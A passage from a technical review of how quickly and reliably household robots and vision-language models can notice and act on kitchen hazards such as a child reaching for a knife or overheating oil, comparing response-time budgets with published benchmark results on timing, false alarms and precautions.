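The deadline for turning off the heat also comes before ignition. In CPSC's *Study of Technology for Detecting Pre-Ignition Conditions of Cooking Related Fires* (1998), oil on electric coils sometimes caught fire after the burner was off, because the coil was still much hotter than the pan. When the testers turned off the burner with 100 millilitres of soybean oil at 330°C, the oil warmed by another 32 degrees. At the small pan's heating rate, this moves the deadline about 73 seconds earlier and leaves roughly 70 seconds to act.

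A robot still has some time to act after ignition. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the flames from 50 grams of oil peaked at 77 centimetres, 73 seconds after ignition. Pans with 100 grams or more boiled over within 100 seconds. Once burning oil runs down the outside of the pan, a lid no longer puts out the fire, so a robot that plans to use one has to cover the pan before it boils over. In the two full-scale kitchen fires that Hamins and colleagues left to burn, conditions at head height exceeded the limits for human safety after 160 and 350 seconds.

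The pan leaves plenty of time, but the robot may not be able to tell early on that anything is wrong. *Study of Technology for Detecting Pre-Ignition Conditions of Cooking-Related Fires* (Johnsson, 1998) compared normal and unattended cooking in 42 tests. Household smoke detectors detected approaching ignition well but also gave many false alarms, and some ordinary cooking, such as blackening fish, produced conditions much like those before a fire. CPSC, however, found that smoke detectors did not respond consistently in its tests and that the temperature of the pan's base was a better indicator.

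A VLM could help by checking whether a cook is standing at the stove with a piece of fish in the pan, and by spotting objects that don't belong on a hob. In tests by Hostikka and colleagues, two commercial stove guards that sense infrared radiation reacted before every oil fire, but not before every fire that started with a pizza box or a pot holder. Such objects took more than six minutes on average to ignite, and a camera can see a pizza box as soon as somebody puts it down.

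### Comparing the three

Subtracting the three response times from these budgets gives the margins below. A minus sign means that the robot acts too late.

| First visible sign | Time budget | Margin at 0.1 s | Margin at 0.5 s | Margin at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's hand starts to move, 0.5 m at a steady 1.6 m/s | 0.3 s | +0.2 s | −0.2 s | −2.7 s |
| Child's hand starts to move, typical reach (measured at ages 5–7, assumed for age 3) | 0.9 s | +0.8 s | +0.4 s | −2.1 s |
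| Child sets off from 2 m away (walking speed assumed) | 2.9 s | +2.8 s | +2.4 s | −0.1 s |
| Cat leaves the floor (calculated, worktop height assumed) | 0.6 s | +0.5 s | +0.1 s | −2.4 s |
| Cat crouches (one-second crouch assumed) | 1.6 s | +1.5 s | +1.1 s | −1.4 s |
| Haze appears over the oil, until the last useful switch-off (estimated) | 70 s | +69.9 s | +69.5 s | +67 s |
| Oil ignites, until the tallest flames (measured) | 73 s | +72.9 s | +72.5 s | +70 s |

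The choice of model hardly matters for the pan. Even if the robot took another 20 seconds to roll to the stove and turn a knob, it would have most of a minute left. An unattended pan of oil is therefore not a fast semantic hazard for any robot in the table, unless the robot misses the haze or the fan removes it.

A three-second response fails in every row for the child and the cat. A half-second response succeeds in four of those five rows, which is a strong argument for faster models. But that half-second has to include the robot's movement. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to pull back its arm, only 0.3 seconds remain for getting a frame, recognising the danger and sending the command. If it needs a full second to move the knife, it will be too late for a typical reach even if it recognises the danger instantly.

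A robot can gain more time by reacting to an earlier sign than by using a faster model. Reacting to the child's first step towards the counter, instead of the first movement of her hand, adds two seconds and leaves even the three-second robot at most a tenth of a second late. But a step towards the counter is weaker evidence of danger, and a robot that raised the alarm at every approach would mostly give false alarms.

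## How early and how reliably do AI models notice them?

The margins for the child and the cat hold only if the robot's model recognises the danger at the first visible sign. Video tests of models released up to the spring of 2026 suggest that it often won't. The more sensitive models detected danger in most of the dangerous clips, but they were poor at identifying when it began and raised alarms in many safe scenes.

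### Finding the last moment to intervene

ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark by Jindal and colleagues, includes 287 video clips of five to ten seconds, made to show a safe scene turning dangerous. The video generator Veo 3 produced them from prompts based on injury reports from US emergency departments. Five people watched each clip and marked the point of no return, the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. The models then had to identify the same moment.

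In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the clips, with a mean error of 0.75 seconds. That is respectable, because people also disagree, and Jindal and colleagues kept clips in which the raters' answers had a standard deviation of up to a second. But the mean error is most of the 0.9 seconds that a child's reach typically takes.

If a robot's estimate of the last moment to act is half a second too late, it fails to prevent the injury, whereas an estimate half a second too early does little harm. The 56% includes errors in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to err on the early side more than GPT-5 did.

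The task is also easier than the one a robot faces, because a model that has the whole clip can find the injury and work backwards from it. A robot has to decide before any injury happens, so the same model would probably score below 56% on live video.

The models recognised danger less reliably in video than in writing, even when given the whole clip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each identified the likely type of injury in more than 90% of written scenarios. Accuracy on video was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, though Gemini's drop was smaller. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a similar gap between written scenarios and a simulated robot.

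### Warnings that come too early or too late

In March 2026, Pu and colleagues published HomeSafe-Bench, a set of 438 clips that each show a household robot doing something dangerous. Annotators marked when the action first heads towards danger (the intent onset), the point of no return and the impact. Pu and colleagues set the deadline for a system to intervene at 200 milliseconds before the point of no return.

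The models watched two seconds of video at a time and either replied that the robot's action was safe or gave the time at which the danger began. A warning between the intent onset and the deadline scores 100 points. The published totals are consistent with 50 points for a warning between the deadline and the point of no return, and 25 for one between the point of no return and the impact. Misses and warnings before the intent onset score zero.

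| Model (scores from March 2026) | Before intent onset | Onset to deadline | Deadline to impact | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7% | 7.3% | 26.5% | 55.5% |
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, had the best overall score on HomeSafe-Bench, at 28.4 points out of 100. It gave a well-timed warning in fewer than a quarter of the clips and a premature one in more than half. Qwen3-VL-4B was rarely premature, but it missed most of the hazards. Some of the premature warnings may have been reasonable, since the annotators themselves differed by about a second on when a hazard began, but that difference can't explain all of them. HomeSafe-Bench also has no safe clips, so it doesn't measure how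 often the models give warnings when there is no hazard.

Pu and colleagues report that their own monitor, HD-Guard, detected 86.5% of the hazards, but it warned before the impact in only 67.6% of the clips. In another 19%, it must have warned after the hazard had already caused harm. The 32.2% of clips listed as missed probably include these late warnings, since adding them to the 13.5% that HD-Guard never detected gives 32.4%, a difference of one clip. The same calculation gives exactly the published missed shares for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

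HD-Guard's small vision-language model labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once, and a yellow one sends recent frames to a large model while the small model continues labelling new frames. HD-Guard's average delay was 3.10 seconds, about half that of a single larger model and almost the same as the 3.07 seconds of the small model on its own.

The scores in the table don't appear to include this delay, because Pu and colleagues graded the time given in each model's answer, not the time the answer would have arrived. They suggest that HD-Guard makes up for the delay by tending to warn early, by 2.39 seconds on average. That would work if every warning were early by about the same amount, but an early warning in one clip doesn't make up for a late one in another. The small model's instructions also define red partly as a collision less than half a second away,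 which a model that takes three seconds to answer can't report in time.

### One correct first warning in five clips

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test of a live monitor because it shows the video as it unfolds and includes scenes where nothing goes wrong. It tested 13 models on 481 clips that lead to an accident and 259 safe ones, covering driving, daily life, industrial work and healthcare.

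In each accident clip, annotators marked the earliest frame that supports a warning, which is when the first sign becomes visible, and the frame in which the accident begins. In the main results, a warning is timely if it comes between these two frames and at least one second before the accident. In one clip, an infant starts to climb the rail of a crib about eight seconds before falling out, so a timely warning could come at any point in the first seven of those seconds.

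At each step, the model received the latest three seconds of video and its notes on what came before, and decided whether to warn. The video then moved on by 0.3 seconds and the model decided again. Playback paused until the model answered, so slower models were not at a disadvantage.

Zhao and colleagues used four metrics, each stricter than the last. The table shows results for two leading models of spring 2026. The Any-Hit figures and Gemini's false-alarm rate are calculated from the published results for each type of clip.

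| Metric | What it counts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-Det | Accident clips with any warning at least one second before the accident, however early | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| Any-Hit | Accident clips with at least one timely warning | 81% | 75% |
| First-Hit | Accident clips in which the first warning was timely | 30.8% | 28.1% |
| First-Act | Accident clips in which the first warning was timely and named the right danger | 20.0% | 14.3% |
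| False alarms | Safe clips with at least one warning | 83% | 46.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best First-Act score of any model, at 20.0%. Scores drop sharply from Any-Hit to First-Hit because models warn repeatedly. A model that warns every few frames will eventually warn at the right time, but by then it has already given one or more false alarms, and a family might have stopped listening.

Gemini 3.1 Pro raised an alarm in 83% of the clips in which nothing went wrong, which strict scoring of early warnings does not explain. Judging models by their first warning may seem harsh, since an early warning can still prevent an accident. Annotators also chose a later time when the start of the danger was unclear, so some sensible warnings probably counted as premature.

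On average across the models, 43% of timely first warnings failed to identify the actual danger. In most of these errors, the model picked the wrong object, such as a bus in the next lane instead of a car pulling out of a parking space. Much less often, it picked the right object but misjudged what it would do. In one clip, a man was about to be hit by the branch he was cutting, and the model warned that he might fall off his ladder.

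How much a robot needs to understand the cause of a danger depends on how it will respond. If it responds to every danger by stopping, it can be wrong about the cause and still prevent the harm, but if it plans to move a knife away from a child, it has to know that the knife is the danger.

When a model's first warning came between the first visible sign of a hazard and the accident, it often left little time to act. Half of these warnings came 1.7 seconds or less before the accident, and 35% came less than a second before. A robot that had to pick up a knife to prevent the accident would often have been too late.

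### Sensitivity and false alarms

Models that caught more dangers also tended to raise more false alarms. Across the 13 models, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the First-Act score and the share of safe clips with an alarm, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They compare this to turning an alarm's sensitivity up or down. The researchers instructed the models to warn only about a concrete, visible risk, and not just because there was ordinary traffic or people were nearby, but many models warned anyway.

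The comparison with a sensitivity dial fits only in part. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation between the models, and some models clearly had better judgement than others. These results, calculated from the published figures for each type of clip, include several examples:

| Model (spring 2026) | Correct first warning in accident clips | Any alarm in safe clips |
|---|---|---|
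| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.0% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.1% | 12% |

Gemini 3 Flash gave as many correct first warnings as Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer false alarms, but no model had both a high rate of correct warnings and a low rate of false alarms.

Models make similar errors when they have only a single picture to judge. Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested 17 VLMs on 100 pairs of generated images, each pairing an emergency with a harmless scene that looks much like it. In one pair, the first image shows a person who needs resuscitation and the second shows a training session with a mannequin. These pairs are much like a hazard and its twin, but they match in appearance rather than in positions and speeds. The models recognised 70% to 100%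 of the emergencies, but they also classed 31% to 96% of the harmless scenes as dangerous. All 17 misjudged the same seven harmless scenes.

In most of the errors, the model identified the objects correctly but misjudged what they meant. Choi and colleagues told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. Those models then raised fewer false alarms but missed more real emergencies. A stricter instruction therefore changes the balance between the two errors without making a model better at telling dangerous scenes from harmless ones.

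One possible cause of false alarms is that models rely on which things usually appear together. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) links false alarms about workers being struck on construction sites to such associations, which can outweigh the positions of things in the image. If the same happens in kitchens, a model might raise an alarm whenever a child and a knife are in the same picture, even if the child is sitting at the far end of the table from the knife.

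False alarms also add up because a monitor checks repeatedly. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) studied assistants that guide people through tasks such as cooking and check for mistakes every five seconds. Qwen3.8-Max, a large recent model, raised at least one false alarm in 52.9% of the steps people did correctly. The assistants were checking for task mistakes rather than dangers, but a safety monitor has the same problem and would have to check far more often.

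Chen also found that a rule that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, scored higher at detecting mistakes on one benchmark than any published model. Anyone reporting a hazard-detection score should compare it with a similar rule, because a fixed timer may also catch some accidents in clips that follow a regular pattern.

### Slow accidents at home

Zhao and colleagues found that models did much better on clips of daily life than on clips of driving. In clips from fixed cameras in homes and elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.7's first warning was timely 56.2% of the time, and it raised an alarm in 22.7% of the safe clips. In one collection of dashcam clips, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. They suggest this is because ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash, while a danger at home tends to look odd, such as an open flame or a stranger at 2:30 a.m.

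The 56.2% is less encouraging for household robots than it seems because it leaves out the quickest accidents. The full set of daily-life clips includes another 71 from a collection of everyday mishaps called OOPS. Across the full set, Claude Opus 4.7's first warning was timely in only 41.3% of clips. That implies a rate of about 14% for the mishaps alone, or roughly 10 out of 71, close to its 12.4% for all the driving clips.

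The main difference may be time. The median time from the first visible sign to the accident was 11.9 seconds in the smart-home clips, 2.1 seconds in the OOPS clips and 2.2 seconds in the driving clips. Once the final second is excluded, a typical OOPS clip has only about one second in which a first warning counts as timely, so even a model that warned at random would do worse on OOPS than on the smart-home clips. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop comes from poor judgement. The cause makes little difference to a robot, which has to respond within that second either way.

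In PaSBench-Video's accident clips, the shortest time from first visible sign to accident is 1.3 seconds, while a child's reach typically takes 0.9 seconds. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a model could stop a child from grabbing a knife.

### What the clips leave out

Most of these clips were generated or simulated, not recorded from real accidents. Veo 3 generated all the ASIMOV clips, and HomeSafe-Bench combines generated video with recordings from a simulator. PaSBench-Video is more realistic because all its driving and daily-life clips are real, but its 79 healthcare and industrial clips come from a video generator.

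Accidents in generated videos tend to be easier to see coming than real ones. For the healthcare clips, Zhao and colleagues prompted for at least four seconds of visible warning before the accident, with the whole body in view of a fixed camera. A real child reaching for a knife may have her back to the robot, and the robot's own arm may hide her hand. People checked the videos in all three benchmarks and removed obvious faults, but subtler errors in how objects move could still mislead a model or reveal the danger.

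Selection probably makes the tests easier too. Jindal and colleagues dropped clips when the raters disagreed too much about the last moment to intervene. Zhao and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, screen the candidates for accidents that were predictable and avoidable, which removed about 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then got the best score. It may have been the best model, but the test could also have favoured it because it included accidents the model had already judged predictable.

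In all three tests, no robot acts on the models' answers, so false alarms cause no delay or annoyance, and a correct warning doesn't have to lead to a successful rescue. The camera also doesn't shake or swing round as the robot turns. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from real mobile robots, but there too the models' predictions did not affect how the robots moved.

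Most of these limits make the models look better than they would in a kitchen. The age of the results has the opposite effect, because developers have released stronger models since the spring of 2026. The scores are more useful as a record of which errors models made than as an estimate of how often a robot bought today would make them.

### Would faster models be enough?

When Zhao and colleagues timed the models on 20 May 2026, the fastest, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds per answer. A model's slowest answers typically took two to five times as long as its median. In half of the accident clips, the accident began three seconds or less after the first visible sign. A model with perfect judgement that took 3.5 seconds to answer would therefore have been too late in more than half of these clips.

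Some of this delay is avoidable. Each answer had to include a reason, a recommended action and updated notes as well as the decision to warn, and most of the models ran on remote servers. Models on hardware that fits inside a robot can be much quicker:

- *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a small model for drones running on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots. In May it took 51 milliseconds to choose an action and 150 to 165 milliseconds to write one to three sentences about the scene.
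- *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), from February, puts the delay of a VLA policy called π0 at about 53 milliseconds on the more powerful Jetson Thor. About half of that time goes on processing the images and the instruction, and the rest on generating the movement.
- *rMuscle* (2026) reports rates of 13.4 to 19.7 runs per second in September for three VLA policies on the same computer.

LiteVLA-H takes 165 milliseconds to describe a scene. If a model could judge danger in that time, the robot would respond in about 0.3 seconds, including 33 milliseconds to wait for a camera frame and 100 to stop a slow arm. That is roughly as long as the child's quickest reach, and well within the other time budgets for the child and the cat. Computing speed would then no longer rule out a timely response, provided that stopping the arm is enough to prevent the harm.

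But these are speeds for moving and describing, and a fast controller may not react to danger at all. *Beyond Behaviour* (October 2026) tested three VLA policies on 306 HomeSafe-Bench clips and 1,200 clips from another collection. Activity inside the models changed as the harm approached. Much of this seems to have been a reaction to movement, since the difference shrank to about a third after allowing for motion and changes in appearance. The most common first response was to move towards the danger. In the larger collection this was true of all three policies, including X-VLA, the fastest of the three models that rMuscle ran on Jetson Thor.

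The strongest evidence against relying on speed is that PaSBench-Video paused playback while the models responded, so response time did not affect their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's First-Act score would still have been 20.0% if it had answered instantly. Higher speed would have let its warnings arrive on time, but would not have changed their content or reduced the false alarms.

A smaller model can save time but raise more false alarms. GPT-5.4 mini was faster than GPT-5.4 and had nearly as many correct first warnings (10.0% compared with 11.9%). But it raised an alarm in 55% of the safe clips, compared with 31% for GPT-5.4, so a robot using it would disturb people more often.

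A faster computer could improve a model's judgement by letting it reason for longer before the same deadline. Zhao and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with minimal reasoning, and it might have scored higher with more. Extra reasoning did help in Jindal and colleagues' test of physical limits, but that test used still images and the models did not have to decide when to act.

Newer models seem to be better at some of this. In *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in October, including GPT-5.6-Luna. Each had to watch a video and decide once a second whether to speak. GPT-5.6-Luna had the best overall score, 46.6 out of 100, and scored 74.6 on warnings of car accidents. However, a correct warning that comes three seconds late keeps 86% of its value. That leniency makes sense for an assistant, but not for a robot next to a child with a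 knife.

Most of the general-purpose models in that test repeated warnings or gave unnecessary ones. Models trained specifically for live video often gave no warning when one was needed. This contrast suggests that training strongly affects when a model gives a warning, and several recent experiments have used training to improve small models.

Cui and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on some existing data and about 1,300 new examples, 600 of them accident warnings. Its score for accident warnings rose from 41.8 to 87.6, higher than GPT-5.6-Luna's. But when early warnings earned no credit, its score rose only from 30.9 to 32.9, so the model had mostly learned to warn sooner. That could save lives on the road, or it could mean the model warns about everything. The test can't show which, because it seems to contain no uneventful drives. A model that never spoke scored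 zero on accident warnings but earned some points on other tasks.

*MoRAL* (August 2026) reports a similar result for driving. A model with eight billion parameters that was not trained for the task recognised 10.8% of the situations that called for emergency braking. A compact model trained for the task recognised 47.8%, or 77 out of 161. The untrained model usually chose too mild a response, while the trained one tended to choose too strong a one.

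Chen's method is more promising because it targets false alarms directly. It trains a model on pairs of moments from the same recording, equally long after a step began. Only one moment in each pair contains something to report, so the model has to rely on the video rather than the elapsed time. In a two-billion-parameter model, this training reduced the share of checks that raised a false alarm from 18% to 7%, using about 15 hours of computing on graphics processors. The model's size stayed the same, so the improvement came from more accurate judgements rather than speed.

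The same idea should suit fast semantic hazards, since a child reaching for a knife and the same child reaching for a spoon make a natural training pair. Apart from narrow detectors that a larger model prepares in advance, this looks like a better route than waiting for today's models to run faster. But the remaining error rate is a problem, because at one check per second, false alarms on 7% of checks would mean about 250 an hour.

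## Can a robot foresee the hazard before it starts?

In those tests, the models had to determine whether harm was developing, often with only a second or two to spare. A robot can also predict what could go wrong in the room in the next minute. A slow model can do this because the prediction depends on precursors, which usually last much longer than the events they lead to. A knife may lie near the edge of the counter for ten minutes before a child reaches for it, and the reach takes about 0.9 seconds. A VLM that needs three seconds per answer is too slow to respond to the reach, but it can check the knife 20 times a minute.

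Suppose the knife is near the edge, a toddler is in the kitchen and the adult has turned away. These conditions usually arise one at a time, so the robot has several chances to act.

| Situation | How long it might last | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Knife near the edge, no child in the room | Minutes | Push the knife to the back of the counter, or put it in a drawer and close the drawer |
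| Toddler comes in, adult still at the counter | A minute | Mention the knife to the adult, or move it while the child is far away |
| Adult turns away | 10 to 30 seconds | Call the adult back, and move the knife only if there is time to finish before the child could arrive |
| Toddler walks to the counter | 2 seconds | Call out and keep its own arm still |
| Toddler's hand moves towards the knife | 0.9 seconds | Almost nothing that depends on a slow VLM |

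The first three durations are guesses about an ordinary kitchen. The last two are the earlier estimates for a child who walks two metres and then reaches half a metre.

The robot's options get worse from row to row because it has less time and because its own actions become more dangerous. Moving a knife in an empty kitchen takes a few seconds, and if the move was unnecessary, the cook has to look for the knife. Once the child is at the counter, moving the knife could hurt her.

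When a robot sees only a precursor to a hazard, such as a knife left out in an empty kitchen, it should take a small, quiet action that does little damage if its guess is wrong. It could put the knife in a drawer, whereas shouting a warning would be a false alarm.

Asking the same question 20 times helps only with errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the model always overlooks a knife half hidden by a tea towel, all 20 answers will be wrong.

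### Turning a list of dangers into limits on motion

The semantic safety filter that Brunke and colleagues built in 2024 is an early example of a system that identifies dangers before the robot moves. It first builds a labelled 3D map. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene, and software outlines the objects in each picture, matches them across pictures and merges them into one cloud of 3D points per object. A model trained on images and text then gives each cloud a label from a fixed list, such as "laptop" or "book".

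A large language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) evaluates the object in the gripper with one object from the map at a time. It selects which positions would be unsafe from 12 relations such as above, under and around. It also outputs whether the arm should take extra care near the mapped object and whether the held object has to stay upright. For a cup of water and a laptop, the output is that the cup must not go above the laptop or tilt, and that the arm should be cautious near the laptop. For a dry sponge, the model sets none of these restrictions.

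The last step turns the answers into geometry. The software fits a smooth, rounded shape around the laptop's points and, for the relation "above", stretches it upwards beyond the arm's reach. The result is a column that the gripper must not enter. The filter's control barrier function, *h*, is zero on the surface of the column, and the filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

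In one demonstration, α(*h*) was *h*² normally and *h*²/4 when the arm had to be cautious. The permitted rate of approach therefore shrinks as the gripper nears the column, and is a quarter as high when the arm must be cautious. To limit tilting, the filter penalises rotation but doesn't forbid it. The filter runs 45 times a second without using the language model again.

To test the filter, Brunke and colleagues steered a real robot arm by remote control through 40 movements with each of three set-ups. The figures are the share of time in which the arm broke at least one limit.

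| Object in the gripper, and surroundings | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water, books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in 40 movements. In a real kitchen, it also stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, people moving bottles by remote control completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

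The researchers counted violations of the same limits that the filter was enforcing, so the zeros are good evidence that the arm stays within the listed limits, but they don't show that the list is right. A separate test compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 constraints that the researchers considered correct. When asked about one pair of objects at a time, GPT-4o identified 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. When asked for the whole list at once, it identified 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their test set, so results might be worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

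A robot carrying a cup can sensibly accept some unnecessary limits in order to miss few dangers, since an unnecessary limit only makes its path longer. The filter suits a robot that is carrying the danger, but it offers little to one standing by while a child is at the counter, because the language model is used to identify only dangers that involve the object in the gripper. A knife lying on the counter creates no rule when the robot is holding a plate. The scenes were also static apart from whatever the robot moved.

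### Keeping the picture of the room current

A robot's map becomes outdated when objects such as knives are moved. Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), including two of Brunke's co-authors, address this problem for a robot arm on a mobile base in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*. While the base drives, the arm points its hand camera at places near the planned path and at objects that may have moved since the last visit. In real-world tests, this gave a more consistent map and a lower navigation risk than a robot that did not choose where to look. The method was designed to avoid collisions, so a robot looking for precursors to hazards would have to choose differently, for example by checking the chopping board more often than the chairs.

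Other researchers have made the rules more flexible. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* describes a reusable database of judgements about pairs of objects, which the robot uses to map risk over a 3D grid of the room. In simulated homes, paths planned with this grid were less exposed to these risks than paths that only avoided collisions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proposes a single filter that can be adjusted with a written constraint while the robot is running, so a new rule needs no retraining.

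*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust how cautious the robot's safety filter is, based on what the camera currently shows. An update takes 0.158 seconds on average, partly because the system reads the probabilities of the model's possible answers instead of waiting for a full sentence. That is fast enough to slow a robot down near a toddler, but adjusting the filter's caution can't remove a hazard, for example by putting a knife in a drawer.

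### Predicting the event itself

A VLM can also predict a particular event. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, it examined a loose ceiling fixture and estimated a range of times when the fixture might fall. The safety filter then considered up to 17 possible release times over the next eight seconds. In one trial, the robot began to brake 2.92 seconds before the fixture came off. The system requested new predictions only once a second, which would be far too slow for reacting to an object already falling, but was enough here because the VLM assessed the fixture before it fell.

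The researchers listed in advance which objects the filter should consider, so the filter gave no protection against anything they left out. In a home, someone or something would first have to add the tea towel next to the burner to that list. An episode counted as safe even if the robot stopped and never reached its goal.

Farooq and colleagues got much weaker results in November 2026 with recordings from real robots. Their three case studies covered a robot moving among people indoors, a TIAGo robot recorded by its maker PAL Robotics, and a robot in outdoor crowds. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. Each model received 2 to 32 recent camera frames, with or without the robot's motion data and laser readings, and classified the current moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

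The answer "potentially unsafe" counted as an early warning. To be useful, it had to leave the robot enough time to react and brake, plus a margin, but come no more than a set number of seconds before that deadline. The researchers tried windows of one to five seconds. These are the results for the 86 unsafe events with the most generous window:

| Model and input | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
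|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames and sensor readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 frames and sensor readings | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

The best configuration gave a useful warning for 22% of the events. With a one-second window, it did so for 9 of the 86 events. A longer history did not reliably help, and Qwen2.5-VL missed more events with 32 frames than with 6.

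The models were also poor at judging the current frame. The highest accuracy was 73.4%, but answering "safe" every time would have scored 71.6%, because most frames were safe. No configuration recognised more than about 1% of the frames that were already unsafe.

The models gave only a label and did not name the danger, so an early "potentially unsafe" may have referred to a pedestrian who had already walked past. If the models had named the danger, it would be reasonable to excuse the warnings that came too early, since a robot that acts on precursors needs warning well in advance.

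The study is also weak evidence about knives and toddlers because its labels depend mainly on distance. In the indoor recordings, for example, a moment was labelled unsafe if a person was closer than 0.6 metres, and potentially unsafe if they were between 0.6 and 1.2 metres away. A laser scanner measures distance directly, so these are hazards for the geometric safety layer. The models were also small and far from the newest. The study does show that a model can warn before 84 of 86 events and still be of little use for braking.

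### Do robots take precautions?

To prevent harm, a robot that notices a precursor must also act on it before the risky step. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 161 simulated household tasks containing 388 risks. About a quarter of the risks call for a precaution before a particular step, such as moving a bottle of oil off the stove before turning on a burner. The rest call for one afterwards, such as turning the burner off. The simulator checks each precaution at the right moment, so an agent that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate gets no credit.

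| Share of precautions taken before a risky step | General reminder about safety | Asked to list the risks first | Told which conditions to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 44.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 62.9% | 100% |

With only the general reminder, the same two models took 81.5% and 90.5% of the precautions that were due after a step. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work these out from the written record of its own actions. For example, an agent that has turned on a stove should later turn it off. Precautions due before a step depend more on looking at the room.

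The models could nearly always act safely when told what to do, so their weak point was noticing the risk. Asking them what could go wrong helped them notice more risks, but they completed fewer tasks. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks with the general reminder and only 53.8% when it had to list the risks first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell much less, from 78.8% to 75.0%.

Models from about a year later did no better on this measure. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same benchmark. The models took about 21% of the precautions required before a step, and about 39% when prompted to reason about safety. Stronger models now exist, and these figures may not hold for them.

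Sima and colleagues increased the share of precautions taken in advance without the usual drop in completed tasks. Their system checks the current state of the room together with the robot's next intended action, and intervenes only if the two match a risk rule. For example, a fragile object on the counter triggers no intervention until the robot plans to wipe the counter. With GPT-4o, the share of precautions taken before a step rose from 15.4% to 70.9%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 77.7% to 81.3%.

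The system also has to keep track of what it can't currently see. In a version that rebuilt its description of the room at every step, a small model took 72.3% of the precautions due after a step, compared with 89.4% for the full system. It missed some partly because a running tap dropped out of the description once it was out of view. A robot that puts down a knife and turns to the dishwasher could lose track of the knife in the same way.

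Early in its training, the system also tended to deal with a risk as soon as it noticed it, so it would turn off the tap before the cup was full.

In IS-Bench, only the agent's own actions change the room, and the agent has access to its own plans. The method is therefore well suited to a robot that is carrying a knife or is about to leave one somewhere. The robot's plan does not include the actions of a bystander, such as a child, so the trigger would have to be a guess about what the bystander will do next.

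### The trouble with listing everything

Regularly asking a VLM what could go wrong produces long lists of hazards. Any kitchen contains glass, cables, hot surfaces and things that could fall, and the VLM's answers will include many of them. If the robot keeps away from everything listed, it will make detours around objects that would never have hurt anyone, and in a small room it may be unable to move at all.

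Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) quantify this objection in *Don't Fool Me Twice*. They queried a VLM every four seconds during 40-second episodes in which a single object disturbed the robot. Each episode produced 30 to 40 possible hazards, so fewer than 5% of them were the real cause. One reason is that danger depends on the robot. A wet floor matters to a wheeled robot but not to a drone, and general knowledge from the internet isn't enough to determine which kind of robot is in use.

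The researchers also planned a test with a real wheeled robot, 0.4 metres wide, in a corridor 2.5 metres wide. The method that lists hazards in advance drew a sphere with a radius of 0.75 to 2.5 metres around each hazard, which left the robot no way through, so they had to drop that method from the comparison.

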